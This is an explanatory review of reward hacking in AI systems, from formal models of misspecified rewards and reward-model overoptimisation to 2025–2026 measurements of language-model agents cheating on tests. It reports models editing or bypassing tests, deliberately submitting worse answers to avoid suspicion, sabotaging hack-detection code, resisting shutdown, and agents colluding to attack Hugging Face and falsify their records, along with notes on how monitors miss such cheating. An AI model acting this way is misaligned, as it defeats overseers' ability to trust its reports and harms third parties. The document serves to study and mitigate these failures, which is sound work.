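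Suppose a system controls two attributes, x and y, whose sum cannot exceed zero. True value is 2 − e^(−x) − e^(−y), but the reward is 1 − e^(−x), which omits y. At x = 1 and y = −1, the reward is 0.63 and true value is −1.1. At x = 3 and y = −3, the reward is 0.95 and true value is −18. The reward can never reach 1, but the system can keep approaching that limit by lowering y to raise x, and each small gain in reward reduces true value by more than the last.

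If true value were x + y, the same trade would do no harm, because each unit of y lost would bring an equally valuable unit of x. The content recommender does some harm, but the harm is limited because pushing diversity below zero would free no attention or screen space. The example therefore does not show the unlimited harm in the theorem.

In this model, a flawed reward can still work well at first. If the reward covers the attributes that matter most at the start, and the system wastes no resources, small increases in the reward also raise true value. Once the system has moved far enough that the omitted attributes matter more, further increases in the reward can lower true value.

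*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) extends this concern to highly capable systems rewarded only for outcomes. An untrained humanoid robot would probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless, whereas a superintelligent robot pursuing an arbitrary goal might rearrange the world to achieve it. Under the paper's conditions, a sufficiently capable system with a fixed reward ends in catastrophe unless the designer supplies an impractically large amount of information about what people want. Limiting the system's capability by the right amount avoids catastrophe and produces valuable results.

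This result rests on the strong assumptions that the system knows its environment, that it finds the policy that earns the most reward, and that optimising an arbitrary goal is much worse than doing nothing in particular. The theorem describes a limiting case, and it does not establish how close a real system must come to that limit before its behaviour becomes dangerous.

### Overoptimising a reward model

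Reward models add another source of error, because developers train them on a limited number of human choices. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how true quality changes as a system optimises harder against such a model. The systems it studied are now old and small, but later research still builds on the curves it reported.

Measuring true quality with people would have required a huge number of human judgements, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges and called its score the gold reward. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the researchers used 90,000 of them to train smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised language models against the proxies and recorded the gold reward.

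The researchers used two methods. In best-of-n selection, the language model writes n responses and the developer keeps the one with the highest proxy score, without changing the model. In reinforcement learning, the developer uses the score to update the model's parameters.

The researchers measured how far each method had moved from the starting model with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the average, over the new system's responses, of the logarithm of how much more probable each response has become. If the new system always gave one response that the old one gave once in 1,000 tries, the KL divergence would be log 1,000, or about 6.9. For best-of-n selection, it is

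log n − (n − 1)/n.

With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold reward closely followed these two curves:

- for best-of-n selection, d(α − βd);
- for reinforcement learning, d(α − β log d).

The constants α and β are fitted to the results and differ between the two methods. Here α is the initial rate of improvement in the first curve, not incentive strength, and β describes how strongly further optimisation reduces that rate. The starting model has a gold reward of zero.

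The slope of the first curve is α − 2βd, so the gold reward peaks at

d = α/(2β), where it equals α²/(4β).

It is back to zero at twice that distance, and beyond that the system does worse than the starting model. The second curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. The table shows the first curve for the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.2.

| Responses to choose from, n | KL divergence | d | Gold reward |
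|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 6.24 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 1.16 |
| 1,000,000 | 12.82 | 3.58 | 1.02 |

Most of the gain comes from the first 100 responses. After the peak, the developer generates many more responses and gets a worse one, even though its proxy score is higher. This is overoptimisation as soon as the curve turns down, but it does not yet meet Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan's definition of reward hacking, because the result is still better than the starting model's.

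Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve using results for n up to 1,000, and the curve then accurately predicted results for n up to 60,000. The curve for reinforcement learning has an infinite slope at the starting model, so it cannot be right very close to that point.

### Why true quality first rises and then falls

Random error in the reward model can explain why true quality rises less than the proxy score. Suppose the score is true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed around zero. A response with a high score is then partly good and partly lucky, and its expected quality is the score multiplied by

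Var(quality) / [Var(quality) + Var(noise)].

If quality and scoring error have equal variance, a response that scores 4 points above average is expected to be only 2 points better than average. Expected quality still rises with the score, so this kind of error cannot make it fall.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike those the reward model was trained on. For example, longer answers may be better throughout the training data, so the reward model learns to score longer answers higher. Optimisation then produces answers longer than any in the data, which score well but are no better or even worse. On this interpretation, β reflects how badly the reward model fails on unfamiliar responses. β fell steadily as the researchers used larger reward models, which is consistent with this explanation, but they did not test it directly.

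This fall does not occur in Baker's model, where each action keeps the same value however much of it the agent does. In overoptimisation, the relationship between the score and true quality changes as the agent's behaviour moves away from the behaviour the developer used to fit the score.

Several other findings bear on how far a developer can optimise against a reward model. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A language model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but both peaked at nearly the same KL divergence. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n selection to achieve a similar improvement, so KL divergence can't be used to compare how hard two methods have optimised. Penalising KL divergence had much the same effect as stopping training early.

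The main limitation is that the gold reward is itself a reward model's score, so the experiment leaves out any gap between human judges' choices and what people want. The proxy and gold models also had similar designs and may have shared errors that two unrelated judges would not. Gao and colleagues warn that the curves may not hold for systems capable enough to manipulate the reward model deliberately.

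### What later work has confirmed and changed

Overoptimisation also occurs in newer methods that train a language model directly on people's choices, without a separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4's judgements of the responses in place of a gold reward, and found that the curve for reinforcement learning also fitted these methods well. But a quadratic in d, the same form as the best-of-n curve, fitted about as well, so the rise and fall are better established than the exact shape of the curve.

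Gao and colleagues had found no simple rule for how the results depend on the amount of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one, along with an explanation for the initial rise. They assume that the true rewards of different responses are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. If K is the KL divergence, they show that for any positive number t the average gain in true reward is at most

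K/t + tσ²/2.

The limit is tightest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K), or about 1.41σd. True reward can therefore rise at most in proportion to d, which matches the initial rise in the best-of-n curve.

The amount of comparison data also limits the gain. A set of M comparisons involves at most 2M different responses, so a reward model that knows only these comparisons can at best pick out the best of 2M. The expected maximum of many normal draws grows only with the square root of the logarithm of their number. Even if every response in the data is relevant to every prompt, the gain cannot exceed σ√(2 log(1 + 2M)). Increasing the data 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, raises this limit only from about 3.8σ to 5.2σ.

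In their experiments, too, more data helped, but slowly. A reward model with 70 billion parameters supplied the gold reward, and the proxies had between 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold reward, compared with 57.1% for a straight line in M. A curve based on log M explained 99.0%, and fitted slightly better than the square root when the labels contained random errors. For the larger proxies with error-free labels, the square root fitted significantly better.

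The theory explains why the true reward rises and why that rise is limited, but not why the reward then falls. Its proof assumes an ideal proxy that scores each response at its expected true reward given the data, so optimising the proxy harder never lowers the average true reward. Real reward models make mistakes on unfamiliar responses, and these mistakes remain the best explanation for the fall. The experiments also used best-of-n selection and a calculation that imitates reinforcement learning, rather than training the policies.

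### Reward hacking as an equilibrium

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, adapt Holmström and Milgrom's multitask model to AI. They argue that hacking is a lasting result of limited evaluation rather than a fault that developers can fix. They call it an equilibrium because the system divides its effort optimally for the objective it has in effect learned, so the distortion persists until that objective changes.

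The system has a fixed budget of effort, B, such as computation, and divides it among N dimensions of quality. Effort eᵢ on dimension i produces quality gᵢ(eᵢ), with diminishing returns. The principal gives each unit of that quality a weight of wᵢ, but the reward covers only K of the N dimensions, with weights rᵢ. The system behaves as if it gave the dimensions these effective weights:

- λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ if the reward measures dimension i;
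- (1 − λ)wᵢ if it does not.

The number λ, between 0 and 1, represents how far the system's behaviour follows the reward instead of the principal's values. At λ = 0 there would be no distortion, and at λ = 1 the system would ignore everything unmeasured. Wang and Huang suggest estimating λ by comparing the system's behaviour with and without evaluation. They do not claim that the system literally calculates these weights.

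Their main proposition is that the system puts less effort into every unmeasured dimension than the principal would choose, as long as both would put in some, and that the principal ends up with less value than the same effort could have produced. The proof uses the ratio of each effective weight to the true one, which is 1 − λ for unmeasured dimensions and higher for all measured ones. At the system's best division of effort, one more unit must bring the same weighted gain in every dimension. Suppose an unmeasured dimension received more effort than the principal would choose. Its returns would be lower, so the common gain would also have to be low. Every dimension with a higher ratio would then also receive more effort than the principal would choose, and the total would exceed the budget.

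This argument is sound given its assumptions. In systems that use software tools, if every pair of tools can interact in a way that affects quality, 10 tools create at least 55 dimensions of quality and 100 tools create at least 5,050. Wang and Huang prove that the share of dimensions that developers evaluate falls towards zero if the evaluation budget grows more slowly than the square of the number of tools. This does not establish their further claim that the distortion must grow as well, because most of the new dimensions might matter very little.

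Wang and Huang present two other claims only as conjectures. The first is that above some level of capability, a system will start to put effort into making its work harder to evaluate, rather than just neglecting what the reward omits. The second is that the principal may then be worse off with a more capable system. Both require the extra assumption that evaluation does not become more effective as systems become more capable, and the paper gives only a partial argument for the first. It also reports no experiments, so even its proven results have yet to be tested on real systems.

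### Where the model goes wrong

The harm a reward does depends on how it weights the dimensions of quality, so counting the dimensions it measures is not enough. Wang and Huang treat a single overall score as the worst kind of evaluation because it compresses all the dimensions into one number. But the principal's own objective is also one number, the weighted sum of all the dimensions. If the reward equalled that sum, the system would maximise exactly what the principal values, without distortion, even though K would be 1. Their proof excludes this case only by assuming that each measure covers a single dimension. A real reward model will hardly ever match the principal's objective exactly.

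They also propose a distortion index, the ratio of effective weight to true weight, which developers could calculate before releasing a system. They claim that if every dimension has the same returns to effort, an index above 1 means the system puts too much effort into a measured dimension. For instance, if a reward model gives more weight to pleasing users than the principal does, the index would predict sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear.

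A counterexample shows that this claim is false. Suppose there are three dimensions, each with a true weight of 1, and quality on each equals the square root of the effort spent on it. Let λ be 0.5. The reward gives the first dimension a weight of 10 and the second 1.2, and omits the third. Because quality is the square root of effort, the effort spent on each dimension is proportional to the square of its effective weight.

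| Dimension | Reward weight | Effective weight and index | Share of effort | Share the principal would choose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 5.5 | 95% | 33% |
| Second | 1.2 | 1.1 | 4% | 33% |
| Third | Not measured | 0.5 | 1% | 33% |

The second dimension has an index of 1.1 but receives only 4% of the effort instead of 33%. The budget is fixed, so the extra effort spent on the heavily rewarded first dimension comes out of the other two. Whether a dimension receives too much effort therefore depends on how its index compares with the rest. In this example, it would need an index above 3.25.

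For the same reason, an index below 1 does not necessarily mean too little effort. If the reward gives two of the dimensions a weight of 0.8 each and omits the third, each measured dimension has an index of 0.9 but receives 43% of the effort. Wang and Huang also claim that a higher index means more effort, but this is guaranteed only when the true weights are equal. A dimension with a true weight of 10 and an index of 1 has an effective weight of 10, so it receives more effort than one with a true weight of 1 and an index of 2.

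Baker's angle θ, between the arrows representing the true weights and the effective weights, is a better guide to the size of the loss. With square-root production, the principal receives a share of the possible value equal to cos θ. In the counterexample, θ is about 43 degrees, so the principal receives 73% of the possible value. If the reward gave the first two dimensions their correct weight of 1 and still omitted the third, the principal would receive 96%. Most of the loss in the counterexample therefore comes from putting too much weight on a dimension that the reward measures, rather than from omitting the third.

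## Reward hacking in language models and its effects on their other behaviour

Since 2025, evaluators have measured how often language models hack their rewards, mostly on programming tasks. Developers can score these tasks automatically with tests that run the model's program on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. A program that does the job will pass, but so will one that is hard-coded to return the expected results for those inputs. Many models now work as agents that can run commands and edit files, so they may also be able to change the tests or find where the expected results are stored.

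### How often o3 hacked

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) provides some of the earliest counts of reward hacking in language models. METR, a non-profit that tests the abilities of AI models, ran OpenAI's o3 on two sets of tasks. On the broader set, HCAST, o3 hacked in 0.7% of runs. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, hacking was more than 43 times as common, which implies a rate of about 30%. On one RE-Bench task, o3 hacked in every run.

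METR suggests that o3 hacked more on RE-Bench because it could read the whole scoring program there, which made the program easier to bypass and may have prompted the model to try. The tasks may also have been harder. A hacking rate is therefore hard to interpret without a description of the tasks.

The measured rate of hacking also depends on how well evaluators detect it. METR looked for runs with implausibly high scores, separately asked another language model to flag suspicious runs, and then checked the candidates by hand. On runs of an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the score search found three hacks and the language model found four, with only two found by both. If the two methods missed hacks independently of each other, the total would be about 3 × 4/2 = 6. Both probably miss the subtlest hacks, so there could be more, and METR thinks its counts may be far too low.

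A modern language model can usually describe what its users want, whereas the CoastRunners system had no means of learning that people wanted it to finish the race. METR asked o3 ten times whether one of its planned hacks followed the user's intention, and it answered no every time. On some other tasks it reliably answered yes, so it did not identify every hack as contrary to the user's intention.

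Telling o3 not to hack made little difference when METR added different instructions to one task and ran each version 20 times. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reprints the results, in which o3 planned a hack in 80% of runs both with the original wording and when the prompt told it not to cheat. The rate was 70% when the prompt told it not to "reward hack", and 95% when the prompt asked for methods that the task's designer probably intended. With only 20 runs per version, an observed rate of 80% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 58% to 92%, so we cannot say which wording worked best, but o3 clearly kept hacking under all of them.

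METR also pays people to attempt its tasks, and pays more for better scores. It knows of only one person who hacked the way o3 did. People have easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, and METR has occasionally seen them do so.

### Tasks that only cheating can pass

Evaluators can largely avoid the problem of detecting reward hacking by setting tasks that have no honest solution. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, took two existing sets of programming tasks and altered the tests to contradict the written instructions. For example, if the instructions imply that a function should return 4 for a certain input, the altered test might expect 5. The researchers told the models to prioritise the instructions, so a model could pass only by disobeying them.

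One version of the benchmark changed a single expected result. GPT-5 passed 76% of these tasks when they came from real software projects, but only 2.9% when they came from short programming puzzles. Another version kept the original test and added one that contradicted it. On the software project tasks in this version, GPT-5 cheated 54% of the time, Claude Opus 4.1 50% and o3 49%. More capable models generally cheated more, although Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7.

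These figures are useful for comparing models and conditions, but they do not estimate how often the models cheat in ordinary work, because a model that can solve a task honestly has less to gain from cheating. The tests also provide known cases of cheating for testing monitors, the language models that evaluators use to look for hacking. Monitors caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on the puzzles but only 42% to 65% on the software projects, so evaluators who rely on them could miss about half the cheating in complex work.

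Prompt wording mattered far more on puzzles with contradictory tests than it did in METR's test. GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under a loose prompt and 1% under the strictest one, while o3's rate fell from over 85% to 33%. The strictest prompt told the model to stop and explain the problem if a test was wrong, and not to write code just to pass it. METR's prompts told o3 what not to do, but gave it no acceptable way to finish without a good score.

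On the software projects, a strict prompt lowered GPT-5's cheating rate only from 66% to 54%. When Zhong and colleagues added an explicit option to stop and ask for human help, GPT-5's rate fell to 9% and o3's fell from 49% to 12%, but the option had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. At least some models therefore cheat partly because they have no approved way to report that they cannot do the task.

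### When cheating hides a model's ability

Cheating also makes it hard to tell how capable a model is. METR usually reports a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) obtained three very different time horizons, depending on how it treated runs in which it had detected cheating.

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
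|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR defined cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software.

Suppose that in ten runs on long tasks a model succeeds honestly twice, cheats five times and fails three times. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure, 40% if the evaluator excludes those runs, and 70% if cheating counts as success. The time horizon is the task length at which the success rate crosses 50%, so it can change a lot depending on how cheating is counted when much of the cheating occurs on long tasks.

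METR does not consider any of its three values reliable. It usually counts cheating as failure, but the model might have solved some of those tasks without cheating. Excluding the cheating runs removed all the data for several long tasks that would have been most useful for measuring the model's limits. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it did not do and produces a figure far beyond the range that the tasks can measure. All three values also depend on how much of the cheating METR detected.

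METR concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was probably not far ahead of other leading models in software and research, based on other test results supplied by OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It was somewhat reassured that the model misbehaved so openly and that OpenAI had detected and reported incidents, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous tendencies. But if a later model showed much less misbehaviour, METR would worry that the model had learned to avoid detection.

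### Other counts from 2026

Rogero, writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an organisation that warns of catastrophic risks from AI, collected several other rates.

| Evaluator | What it examined | What it counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Claude Opus 4.6 on an early version of MirrorCode, a set of coding tasks | Attempts in which the model tried to hack | About 80% |
| Cursor, a maker of coding software | Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro, a set of software repairs | Successful repairs that retrieved a known solution | 63% |
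| Transluce, a research organisation | Coding agents at work for real users | Sessions with severe cases of overstating success or weakening checks | Nearly 2% |

The rates measure different things, so they cannot be used to rank the models. Cursor's figure is a share of successful attempts, not all attempts, and another AI model made the judgements. Programmers would also normally look up a published fix unless the task forbade it. The last row is closest to ordinary use, but it includes only the worst cases.

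Results also differ on whether more capable models hack more. They generally did on ImpossibleBench, but they hacked less on SpecBench, a benchmark Rogero cites. Results from another benchmark showed that models that do not hack on standard tasks may start to do so on harder versions. A more capable model can find more hacks but needs them less on any given task, so the trend may depend on how hard the tasks are for each model.

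More capable models may also hide their hacks better. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites a case from the system card of Claude Mythos, the safety report Anthropic published with the model. Claude Mythos gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then deliberately submitted a worse solution, reasoning that a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". METR's search for implausibly high scores would miss such a case.

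### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must break into a target program through a specified weakness. The benchmark's makers estimate that 30% to 40% of the targets cannot be broken into that way. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

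The agents had already worked out how to produce the answers they needed, but they believed the scorer would read the record of their work and reject any answer obtained in the wrong way. They therefore wanted to know how the scorer worked, and METR judged that this, rather than stealing answer keys, was the main motive for the attack. In fact, OpenAI's version of the test did not check how the agents had obtained their answers, so they could have received full marks without attacking anyone.

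Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined anyway, often reasoning that it would help the group. At least 20% of the agents METR examined were clearly interested in falsifying the record of their own actions. About 7% of the records contained falsified entries, and as far as METR could tell, these were all small tests.

The incident is strong evidence that agents can go to great lengths to score well on a test. It does not show which training incentives produced that tendency, because METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded the behaviour's origins in training from the investigation.

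Training is still a plausible cause. OpenAI has said that agents had used unauthorised message boards during training since May, and Rogero argues that continued training reinforced their cooperation in finding exploits. To confirm this, investigators would have to show that runs with such cooperation earned more reward and that the behaviour then became more common. One researcher told METR that the agents had also been trained to work with other agents. Some may therefore have joined the attack because they had learned to accept other agents' requests, rather than to get a higher score.

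Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gain information for the others. This could still be consistent with each agent pursuing its own score, because many of them had little to lose. Agents acting as recruiters approached others that were near the end of their budget, and argued that agents which had already seen an answer improperly would receive no credit anyway.

According to The Decoder, a technology news site, METR says that in a fuller investigation, outside researchers should be able to run the models in similar situations, search the training data for similar incidents, and remove parts of that data to see whether the behaviour changes. In this case, three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and left much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. METR warns that it cannot rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol misled them.

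### From hacking to other misbehaviour

Training a model to misbehave in one narrow way can make it misbehave in others. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained language models to write insecure code without telling the user it was insecure. The models then gave harmful and deceptive answers to questions unrelated to code. Researchers call this spread emergent misalignment.

In *School of Reward Hacks* (2025), Mia Taylor and colleagues tested whether training a model on even harmless reward hacks could change its other behaviour. They collected over a thousand examples of an assistant gaming the scoring rules for small tasks, such as writing a poem or a short program, and trained several models to imitate them. The models then gamed scoring rules they had not seen before. GPT-4.1 also encouraged users to harm others and tried to avoid being shut down, although none of the examples showed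 such behaviour. Not every model developed these broader problems.

These models learned from written examples, whereas models usually learn to hack when a hack earns reward during training. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied this more realistic case in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025). They first told a model about some hacks, either in extra training documents or in its prompt. They then used reinforcement learning to train it on coding tasks they knew to be hackable, taken from Anthropic's production training.

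As the model learned to hack its rewards, its other behaviour worsened. It reasoned about harmful goals, cooperated with malicious users and pretended to share its developers' aims. When asked to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of cases. Further training on human preferences in ordinary chats made it behave well there, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent.

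The extra documents might have contributed to the result. In a preliminary study, *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues found that training on documents that only discussed a model's tendency to hack could make it hack more or less often.

An independent replication found the same spread without such documents. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained Meta's open model Llama 3.3 70B on 103 coding problems with incorrect tests, and included hints about possible hacks in its prompt. They then averaged ten measures of misbehaviour, including whether the model would use blackmail to stop the introduction of a monitoring system and whether it would frame a colleague. Misbehaviour rose as the model began to hack, but not in runs where it never learned to hack, which makes it less likely that reinforcement learning in general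 was responsible.

Other replications have been less successful. Golechha and colleagues (2026) trained several open models on programming contests. The models consistently learned to hack, but misbehaved more broadly only in some cases. In another experiment, Kimi K2.5 and gpt-oss-120b learned to hack a varied set of coding tasks without any hints. They also hacked more on some unfamiliar tasks, but showed almost no broader misbehaviour, even though both models can become broadly misaligned after training on written examples.

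The hints may explain part of the difference by leading a model to treat various tricks as instances of one bad trait. A model that discovers many separate tricks might instead learn each as a technique for a certain kind of task. The experiments also used different models and training methods, so neither explanation is firmly established. Some researchers say that earlier attempts to produce the spread failed and went unpublished. If so, the published results make the spread seem more reliable than it is.

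### Permission to hack

MacDiarmid and colleagues prevented most of the spread from hacking to other misbehaviour by changing one line of the training prompt. The new line told the model that hacking was acceptable, a method called inoculation prompting. The model still hacked in over 99% of cases, but its broader misbehaviour was 75% to 90% lower. Jose and Stastny found a similar benefit, with scores close to those of models that had never learned to hack, but Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit in the models they tested.

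Where the method works, the model takes much the same actions and earns much the same reward as before, so hacking alone cannot explain the spread. A likely explanation is that models learn from human writing to associate cheating with other bad conduct. Rewarding forbidden cheating may then encourage the other bad conduct too, whereas cheating with permission is closer to following instructions. If so, forbidding the hacks while still rewarding them should make the spread worse. The researchers who trained Kimi K2.5 and gpt-oss-120b tried this and found almost no change, though their models had shown no spread even before the hacks were forbidden.

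Jose and Stastny also tried to give the model the same message in advance, by training it on about 56,000 invented documents that presented hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws in their tests. The model then spoke more favourably of hacking, even when challenged, and approved more of its own hacks. But after it learned to hack, it misbehaved more than a model that had never seen the documents. Runs with the documents scored 0.37 to 0.55 for misbehaviour, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for runs without them. Only one of the 126 ways of dividing the nine runs into groups of four and five would give so large a gap.

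A model's statements about hacking are therefore a poor guide to how learning to hack will change it. Jose and Stastny suggest that the documents strengthened the existing link between hacking and misconduct instead of breaking it. In a further experiment, they used documents to link hacking with particular ethical views, and the model adopted those views once it learned to hack. This method seems to create new associations more easily than it removes existing ones.

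Permission may also hide some of the misbehaviour rather than prevent it. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found that models can pass standard tests but misbehave when a prompt resembles their training. For example, they trained GPT-4o on 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary helpful answers. The model gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of ordinary questions, but to 22.3% when the prompt asked it to format its answers like code.

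The same happened after training with prompts that gave the models permission to misbehave. The models behaved well under ordinary prompts, but prompts similar in form to the permission could set off the misbehaviour, even if they meant the opposite. Telling such a model not to misbehave might therefore cause it to do so.

This criticism applies less directly to reward hacking, because Dubiński and colleagues used written examples of insecure code, lies and an evil persona rather than reinforcement learning on hackable tasks. The effect was weaker when the examples came from the model itself or included its reasoning. Anthropic has used permission-giving prompts in its production training, where the examples probably come from the model itself and include its reasoning.

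### Habit, misunderstanding or pursuit of the score

A reward hack can have at least three causes, which lead to different predictions about the model's behaviour. The model may have learned a trick in training, like the circling in CoastRunners, and repeat it wherever it seems to fit. It may have misread the instructions, such as by taking "pass all tests" as the whole task. Or it may represent how the grader works and choose whatever it expects to score well, which researchers call reward-seeking.

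| Change | Learned habit | Misread instruction | Pursuit of the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain clearly what the user wants | Little effect | Hacking stops | Hacking continues if the model still expects it to score well |
| Use an unfamiliar scoring system | Hacking falls unless an old trick works | Hacking depends on the wording | The model looks for new ways to score |
| Change the model's belief about what the grader rewards | Little effect | Little effect | Behaviour follows the new belief |

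Misunderstanding cannot explain the cases in which o3 said that its plan went against the user's intention. GPT-5 almost stopped cheating on the puzzles under the strictest prompt, so misunderstanding may explain some of its cheating there. But that prompt might also have changed what GPT-5 expected the grader to reward, so it may still have been pursuing the score.

Kimi K2.5 and gpt-oss-120b behaved more as the habit explanation predicts. On unfamiliar tasks, they often tried the first trick they found and then gave up, even when a better way to raise the score was available. However, a model that was aiming for a high score but explored poorly could show the same pattern.

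Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested the third prediction directly. They trained two copies of a model, each on a different set of invented documents. One set said that the grader rewarded completing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the other said the reverse. They then gave each copy a coding task that it could complete only by breaking a promise to its supervisor.

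The experiment used copies of o3 saved during a training run that was meant to improve its abilities and included no safety training. A late copy broke the promise 87% of the time if the documents described the grader as rewarding completion, and 9% if they described it as rewarding honesty. For an earlier copy, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training.

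The late copy might simply have been more easily influenced by any document. The researchers tested this with beliefs about harmless coding-style preferences. The model increasingly sided with the grader against users or developers, while its choices between parties other than the grader changed much less. Greater suggestibility alone therefore does not explain the trend, although its size differed between tasks.

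Training a model to hack also made its behaviour depend more on what it believed about the grader. Changing those beliefs shifted gpt-oss-120b's behaviour by an average of 33 percentage points before this training and 86 points after it. The model was responding to new information about what would score well, which it could not have done if it had learned only a fixed set of tricks.

These experiments did not test the released version of o3, and safety training might have changed the results. The method also cannot distinguish a model that pursues a high score for its own sake from one that seeks approval to protect some other aim. The same model may pursue the score in coding tasks but not in ordinary conversation, so a result in one setting does not show why it hacks its reward in another.

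The agents that attacked Hugging Face reasoned at length about how the scorer worked, as score-seeking models would. A test of this kind could show whether different beliefs about the scorer would have changed their behaviour. But about 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI has since deactivated and closed to researchers.

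## Ways to reduce the distortion

A principal can limit the harm from a bad measure by weakening the reward, and in the home-contractor model the principal does best by removing it altogether. But a weaker reward reduces effort that the principal wanted. The principal may do better by changing the job, improving the measure or keeping the criteria uncertain. The developer of an AI system can also limit how far training changes the system.

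### Banning competing activities

An employer can encourage a task by paying more for it or by removing the alternatives. Holmström and Milgrom model a worker who divides her time between her employer's task and personal activities such as private phone calls. The employer can either ban an activity or allow it without limit, since a complete ban is easier to enforce than a rule that calls may take up 2% of the day.

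At incentive strength α, an employee continues each personal activity until another hour of it is worth only α to her. In this model α also fixes her total hours, so every hour of personal activity is an hour not spent on the employer's task. The employer also benefits from her enjoyment of these activities, because it can pay her a lower salary. It should therefore allow an activity only if the time she would spend on it is worth more to her than the displaced work is worth to the employer.

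Suppose an hour of an employee's work is worth 1 (p = 1) and she receives a share α of that value. If h hours of some other activity are worth 1.5h − h²/2 to her, she spends 1.5 − α hours on it. At α = 0.2, she spends 1.3 hours on the activity, which is worth about 1.1 to her but displaces work worth 1.3, so the employer should ban it. At α = 0.8, she spends only 0.7 hours on it, which is worth about 0.8 to her and displaces work worth 0.7, so the employer should allow it.

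Employers should therefore ban more activities where noisy measures keep performance pay weak. This may be why salespeople on commission have more freedom than office staff on fixed wages. The theory also predicts stronger performance pay for people who work from home. Holmström and Milgrom thought this matched casual observation, but they did not test it. However, bans also rule out activities that would be worthwhile in moderation.

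A developer does something similar when it stops a system from editing its tests or using the internet. These limits don't require a better reward, but they work only while the technical barrier holds. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had found a way around the separation OpenAI intended.

### Dividing the work

Holmström and Milgrom conclude that each task should have one responsible worker. If two workers share a task, each needs a reward for it, so both bear the risk from its noisy measure. With α = 1 and rσ² = 1, that risk costs each worker 0.5, so sharing the task doubles the total from 0.5 to 1. When tasks are small, an employer can reassign the shared ones without changing anyone's total hours.

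They also find that one worker should do the tasks that are easiest to measure and another should do the rest, even if the two are equally able. The first worker should have strong incentives and work harder. In the teacher example, a bonus for basic skills could not take a teacher's effort away from reasoning if a colleague taught reasoning instead.

Grouping tasks this way can also reduce risk. In the model, a worker neglects any task that pays less for her effort than her others, so the employer must pay her the same effective rate on all of them. That rate equals her marginal cost of effort, which is lower if she works less. A lower rate makes her pay vary less with noise in the measurements, so the employer should give the noisy tasks to the worker with the lighter load.

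Suppose two workers share one unit of exactly measured work and one unit of noisy work, each made up of many small tasks. Each worker's effort cost is half the square of her total work, and rσ² is 1 for the noisy tasks. If both do the same amount of work, the total cost of effort and risk is 1.5, however they divide the tasks. If one does all the exactly measured work and a seventh of the noisy work, and the other does the remaining noisy work, the total falls to 1.43.

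Some tasks cannot be split between people. For example, the person who assembles a clock controls both the speed and the care of the work. Separating tasks also loses any benefit of giving complementary tasks to the same person. Holmström and Milgrom describe the model as a first pass and do not directly test its implications for how to group tasks.

Developers can likewise have one AI system write a program and another test it, so that neither controls both the work and its assessment. But two systems with similar training may make the same mistakes or cooperate. The argument about risk does not apply here, because software under ordinary training has no aversion to risk.

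### Audits

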